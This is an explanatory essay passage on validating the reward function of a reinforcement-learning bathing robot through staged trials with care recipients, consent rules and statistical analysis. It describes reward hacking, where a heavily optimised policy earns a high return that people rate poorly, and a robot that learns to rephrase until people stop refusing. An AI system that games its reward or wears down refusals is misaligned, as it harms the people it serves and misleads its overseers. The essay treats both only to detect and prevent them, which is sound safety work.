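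These checks take only a few days, so they are a sensible first screen. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and considers searching for unintended incentives by hand impractical in a domain that complex. Care recipients can rank a few recordings of simulated baths, and the team can use their rankings to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People may still dislike the baths produced by a reward that passes all these tests.

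### When a harm should be a hard limit

A robot that is still clumsy may learn from a penalty of 150,000 points to do nothing. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest starting with a small penalty, then raising it to its proper value as the robot improves. For some harms, a limit outside the reward is simpler and safer.

A weighted penalty suits things that people trade against each other. Many would accept a slightly cooler bath if it were over sooner. A hard limit makes more sense when a harm is serious or irreversible, or when people say that no amount of cleanliness would make up for it. The robot must also be able to detect the event or something that reliably comes before it. Painful force and continuing after a "no" both meet these conditions. A separate controller can stop the arm at a set force, regardless of the learned policy's output.

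Vetoing unsafe behaviour only during training is weaker protection. Song and colleagues' caregiver model still committed violations after such training. A policy that breaks a hard limit therefore fails the validation study, regardless of its return.

A trial with people can't prove that a serious harm is rare enough. If nobody gets hurt in 96 baths, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual approximation of three divided by the number of baths. At that rate, someone washed every day would get hurt about 11 times a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 baths without an injury, so most of the evidence that serious harm is rare has to come from mannequins and tests of the controller.

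### Choosing policies that could prove the return wrong

The policies should cover a wide range of returns. Some can come from early in training and others from finished runs with different algorithms. At least one should be heavily optimised, because the study could otherwise miss reward hacking. For example, researchers could train a policy ten times as long as usual or keep the best of 100 runs.

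The team should also include policies that were not trained on the reward, such as RABBIT's programmed strokes or movements copied from people. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied adults and had a robot repeat some of the movements on a mannequin. The simulator can run and score these policies too. Two policies should have nearly equal returns but different styles, one quick and firm and the other slow and light. If people clearly prefer one, the return leaves out something that matters and fails the last of Prentice's criteria.

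A bath from a care worker is also a useful comparison, although it has no simulated return. The RABBIT study assumed that expert caregivers would score 5 out of 5 on every question, but ordinary care may be much worse. In *Not as simple as it seems*, observers watched staff in eight nursing homes give 50 bed baths. Staff failed to clean properly in 88% to 100% of baths, depending on the part of the body. The observers judged cleaning technique, not whether residents found the baths comfortable.

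### From mannequins to weeks at home

The first tests use virtual reality and mannequins. Virtual reality shows how people move when a robot arm approaches, but they can't feel the washcloth. Contact can be measured with sensors on a mannequin, although the mannequin doesn't react to the robot. When Lakshmipathy and colleagues' robot replayed clinicians' movements without adjustment, it often lost contact with the mannequin or pressed too hard, because the mannequin's shape differed from the computer model. The researchers fixed this by putting a pressure-sensing glove on the robot's hand and adjusting the arm until the pressure matched the clinician's.

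In Erickson and colleagues' virtual-reality study, no bathing policy succeeded with anyone. Those policies would all have tied on success rate, so this stage needs finer measures, such as the share of the arm washed and the person's rating.

If a policy looks dangerous at this stage, the team never tests it on people but keeps it in the results, at the bottom of the ranking. Dropping it would make a return that favoured a dangerous policy look like a better predictor of care outcomes than it is.

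Next, care recipients try the remaining policies under supervision. With eight policies, 24 people could each have four baths on different days, which gives 96 baths, or 12 per policy. This number is realistic because *SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) reports 96 bathing trials with 12 people, comparing a soft washing tool with a rigid one.

A computer picks each person's policies and puts them in random order, so that tiredness and growing familiarity don't favour any policy. The person, the care worker and the observer don't know which policy has which return, and nobody who trained the robot collects the answers. People first practise with a policy that isn't in the study. Ratings alone may not separate good policies. RABBIT's participants gave it an average of 4.83 out of 5 for comfort, which leaves little room for a better policy to score higher. The observer should therefore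 also ask whether today's wash was better or worse than the last one.

Only two policies go on to the home stage, because testing all eight for four weeks each would take 32 weeks per person. Both have to be safe, and their returns should differ clearly. Each person has one policy for four weeks and the other for the next four, again in random order. At home, the team can also record the caregiver's time, how often the person chooses the robot when a care worker is available, and the person's wellbeing, using a questionnaire such as ASCOT. Two policies are too few to measure a correlation, but the team can see whether the one with the higher return leaves people better off after the novelty has faded.

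### People who can't answer a questionnaire

A person who cannot speak may still be able to make decisions. Someone with paralysis, for example, may be able to give precise answers with eye movements or a head-operated switch, given enough time and the right equipment.

Trained observers can record signs of distress in people with advanced dementia. Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues used this method in *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention*, a trial in which nursing-home staff learned gentler ways to bathe residents. The trial began with 240 residents in six homes. Observers who didn't know which homes had received the training noted every 30 seconds whether the resident was, for example, hitting, shouting or asking for help.

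During training, the observers agreed fairly well on whether any physical aggression or agitation had occurred (a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on verbal behaviour (0.56). Agreement was only 0.27 for calling for help or protesting, partly because some observers classed the same sound as yelling. Since a protest ought to stop a bath, anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot if they suspect a protest, without waiting for the others to agree.

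Fewer signs of resistance do not always mean better care. *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training video behind this programme treats cleanliness as non-negotiable and a refusal as a problem for staff to get around. In one scene, a resident doesn't want a bath, so the aide offers a "wash up" instead, and the narrator praises this as skilful. The resident may have objected only to the bath, but a robot that had learned to rephrase the question until people gave in would also produce calm recordings. The paper doesn't oppose all washing that someone has refused, since skin damage and infection are real dangers, but its criticism is a good reason to count refusals as a separate outcome.

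Stopping at a refusal also affects the distress scores. A ten-minute bath has 20 half-minute intervals. Suppose one person shows distress in four of them but finishes the bath, and another protests in the second, so the robot stops.

| | Finished bath | Stopped bath |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals observed | 20 | 2 |
| Intervals with distress | 4 | 1 |
| Share of time in distress | 20% | 50% |

The stopped bath looks better if the team counts distressed intervals and worse if it uses the share of time spent in distress, as Gozalo and colleagues did. Neither measure includes the person's refusal. The team should decide beforehand to rank a refused bath below every accepted one, and report the number of refusals separately.

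### Consent to an experimental bath

People who can consent should do so before the study and again before each bath. They should be able to stop without giving a reason, and still receive full payment and an ordinary wash. The stop signal has to work in the position the robot puts them in, and the team can check this on the mannequin.

For people who can't consent, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires permission from a legal representative. According to Clinical Leader (2024), such research must also address the health needs of the people involved unless there is no alternative. A study of a bathing robot meant for people with dementia could meet this condition, but a study that included them only to get more participants could not.

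A relative's signature doesn't override the person's own objection. Under *Part 1 Persons who lack capacity* of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, researchers may do nothing to which the person appears to object, including by showing signs of resistance. There are narrow exceptions, such as protecting the person from harm, but a routine wash by an experimental robot would be hard to justify under them when a care worker could do it. The UK Health Research Authority's guidance, *Compliance with national legislation regarding Adults unable to consent*, lists separate laws for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

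The study needs a separate agreement on privacy. In Gozalo and colleagues' study, observers took notes on a handheld device because this was less intrusive than the video used in an earlier trial. A robot may need cameras to find a person's arm, but the team can usually keep the force and position data and delete the images.

### Reading the results

Suppose that the eight policies produce these results, where willingness is the average answer to the main question.

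| Policy | Training | Return | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stopped very early | 40 | 35 |
| B | Stopped early | 62 | 31 |
| C | Programmed strokes | 85 | 58 |
| D | Copied from clinicians | 97 | 54 |
| E | Finished | 110 | 63 |
| F | Finished | 121 | 66 |
| G | Finished | 130 | 71 |
| H | Ten times as long | 158 | 44 |

The main result is the rank correlation, because only the order of the returns matters for choosing a policy. Here the correlation is 0.60. Without H, the heavily optimised policy, it would be 0.93, and a team that had left H out would have reported a near-perfect proxy. Among the four policies with the highest returns, the ones a care home would consider, the correlation is −0.2.

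The share of wrong choices is easier to understand. Eight policies make 28 pairs, and in seven of them (25%) people prefer the policy with the lower return. Some of these mistakes hardly matter, since A and B are both bad and only four points apart. If the groups had agreed beforehand to count only differences of 15 points or more, 14 pairs would remain, and three of them (21%), all involving H, would be ordered wrongly by return. The team should also report how much willingness is lost by choosing on return alone. Choosing H over G loses 27 points.

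The team then repeats the analysis for each disability, because a quick, firm policy might suit people with paralysis and hurt people with painful joints. But splitting 12 baths per policy between three groups leaves only four in each, which makes the averages much noisier. Suppose the standard deviation of individual ratings of a policy is twice that of the policies' true averages. The noise then reduces the correlation to about 87% of its true value with 12 baths per policy, and to about 71% with four. A true correlation of 0.69 would come out at about 0.60 across all groups and 0.49 within one group. A lower correlation in one group is therefore weak evidence that the return works less well for those people, unless it is compared with other groups' correlations based on equally few baths.

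If possible, the team should also calculate the simulator's reward from sensor data during the real baths. If the real-bath return predicts care outcomes well but the simulated return predicts them badly, this suggests a fault in the simulated person. If both predict badly, the reward itself is probably at fault.

### What a precise answer would cost

A correlation of 0.60 from eight policies is compatible with almost anything. Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval in three steps:

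1. Convert the correlation *r* to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For 0.6, z is 0.693.
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of policies. For eight policies this is 0.877, so z runs from −0.183 to 1.570.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations, which gives −0.18 and 0.92.

The return might predict care outcomes very well, or it might be slightly negatively correlated with them. With 30 policies, the same correlation has an interval of 0.31 to 0.79. Accurate intervals for rank correlations are a little wider.

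| Policies | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 | Baths, at 12 per policy | People, at four baths each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 | 96 | 24 | 432 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 144 | 36 | 648 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 360 | 90 | 1,620 |

The staff hours assume that an operator, a care worker and an observer each spend an hour and a half on every bath. At $50 an hour, staff would cost $21,600 for eight policies and $81,000 for 30, not including robots, recruitment or the home stage. That is a lot for an academic laboratory, but not for a company about to sell a bathing robot.

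Testing the same eight policies on more baths would be a poor use of the money. Dividing 360 baths among eight policies would make the averages more accurate and raise the expected correlation to about 0.66, but the interval would still run from −0.08 to 0.93 because there would be only eight policies. Thirty snapshots from a single training run don't count as 30 policies, since they probably behave alike. If the correlation is only 0.6, even 30 policies are too few to show that a return is a strong proxy. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.5 would take about 190 policies.

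Teams without the resources to test whether the return predicts care outcomes can reasonably use it to discard obviously bad policies, then let care recipients choose among the last two or three. This doesn't validate the return, but it gives a care home a way to decide which policy to use.

Comparing two policies can also require many people, because distress varies so much. In Gozalo and colleagues' trial, the share of bath time with aggressive or agitated behaviour had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If each person has one bath under each policy and the two results correlate at 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require about 71 people. Detecting a 4-point difference, roughly the improvement that the training achieved, would require about 440. Several baths per person would lower both numbers.

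NICE's *Dementia Appendix G* (2017), an evidence review by England's health guideline body, includes a trial of towel baths with 24 people in each group. People given towel baths were agitated or aggressive for 11 percentage points less of the time than those given usual care, but the 95% interval ran from 24 points less to 1 point more.

Long studies also lose participants. Of the 240 residents Gozalo and colleagues first observed, 123 completed the data collection, at least 53 died, and 14 refused to continue. An eight-week home study should lose far fewer, but the team has to record why people leave, because those who disliked the robot are the most likely to drop out.

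### Retraining and the signs of a failing proxy

A good correlation applies only to the policies in the study, and the developers will go on to train new ones. The team therefore trains a fresh set of policies on the same reward, with new random starting points and at least one longer run. It records the ranking that the returns predict before repeating the supervised baths. If the prediction fails, the first result was specific to the original policies and doesn't validate the reward. The team needs to test again after any change to the robot, the simulator or the reward weights.

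The team can watch for trouble between these tests too.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The return keeps rising but people's ratings level off or fall | Reward hacking, or a reward that has no more to teach | Go back to the last policy that people liked, and stop training there until the reward is fixed |
| The policy with the highest return moves in a way no caregiver would | A loophole | Edit the odd movement out of the recording, recalculate the return, and fix the reward if the return falls |
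| High returns in simulation, low returns in real baths | Simulated people unlike the real ones | Measure how real people differ, then retrain |
| High returns in real baths, low willingness | A missing outcome | Ask people what was wrong, and add it to the reward or judge it separately |
| Good prediction overall, bad for one disability | A reward that suits the majority | Stop using the return for that group, and set its limits and weights with its members |
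| Good prediction for half-trained policies only | A return too coarse for close choices | Use it to discard bad policies, and let people choose among the rest |
| Less resistance, but no fewer first refusals | A robot that wears people down | End the bath at the first "no" and count it as refused |
| A high return alongside a broken hard limit | A harm that the reward treats as affordable | Withdraw the policy and enforce the limit outside the reward |

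The test for a loophole in the second row comes from Knox and colleagues.

A team that records only returns will miss most of these signs, so someone has to keep asking the people the robot washes about their baths after it goes into use. One question after every tenth bath would give a person washed daily about 36 chances a year to say that the baths had got worse.
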